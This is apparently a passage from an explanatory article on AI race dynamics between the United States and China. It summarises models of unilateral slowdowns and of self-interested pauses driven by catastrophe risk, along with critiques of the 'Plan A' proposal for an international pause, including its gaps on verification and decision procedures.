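Gan also tests what happens if the leader slows down under domestic rules while the follower races. The company leaders' slowdown could create this situation if China did not join. A monthly limit on risk and a rule that researchers must use older models to build new ones both lower the danger from the leader's own AI. But the limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the rule raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

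Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in research, which is a milder version of the second rule, for which Gan measures the wait in months. Slowing down alone can still reduce the risk if the delay is spread out. The risk falls to 41 percent if the leader devotes 5 percent of its compute to improving AI and 25 percent to safety throughout.

### Self-interest without monitoring

Gan assumes that each country would rather advance than pause if nobody were watching. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that fear of losing control could be enough to make a country pause. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely.

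In their model, a country gets 1 for winning safely. Racing makes a country faster but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Everyone then suffers a loss of *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries, when the winner takes everything and both have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to win, their formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
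- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, but races if it expects the other to race.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, monitoring mainly reassures each country that the other is pausing, since neither wants to cheat if the other pauses. A smaller prize for winning also helps. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

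The problem is different when one country has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, it pauses whatever the follower does once *C* is above about 1.4. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to win. Between those values only the leader would pause, which is a poor basis for a negotiated pause.

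Extinction would surely be many times worse than losing a race, so on these numbers a government convinced of a 15 percent risk should pause. The argument depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings, new government institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are signs of concern, but they had not led any government to stop development. Roussel and colleagues also quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and noted that the head of Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

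The model has not been peer reviewed. It also lets each country choose only once, so it can't show how long a moratorium would last. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a country would pause until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of moving first. A pause that began out of self-interest could therefore end for the same reason, perhaps without notice, so monitoring would still be needed.

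### Critics of Plan A

Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Plan A partly concedes this, since it assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, though it tries to portray China's behavior realistically. Alexander argues that China might agree because it shares some American fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The same reasoning suggests that the United States would be harder to persuade. The column also notes that some supporters of faster AI deny that there is any danger.

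Plan A's public research worries some people who accept that AI is dangerous. Openness makes it harder for a company or government to hide a breakthrough, but it also spreads any discovery that lets a powerful AI run on modest hardware. Alexander acknowledges that once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer rule out cheating. He sees this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades. Scher and colleagues would ban the research instead, which reduces this risk but requires governments to police research as well as chips.

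*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, supports the plan's openness but objects that it has "no actual decision procedures". The critique calls the plan half a deal because it details how to make compute visible but not how the parties would reach decisions. This gap matters most in 2040, when American scientists might conclude that the new AI is safe while Chinese scientists do not. If both governments must agree to restart, the pause continues and compute keeps accumulating, but if either can restart alone, the less cautious one sets the restart date for both.
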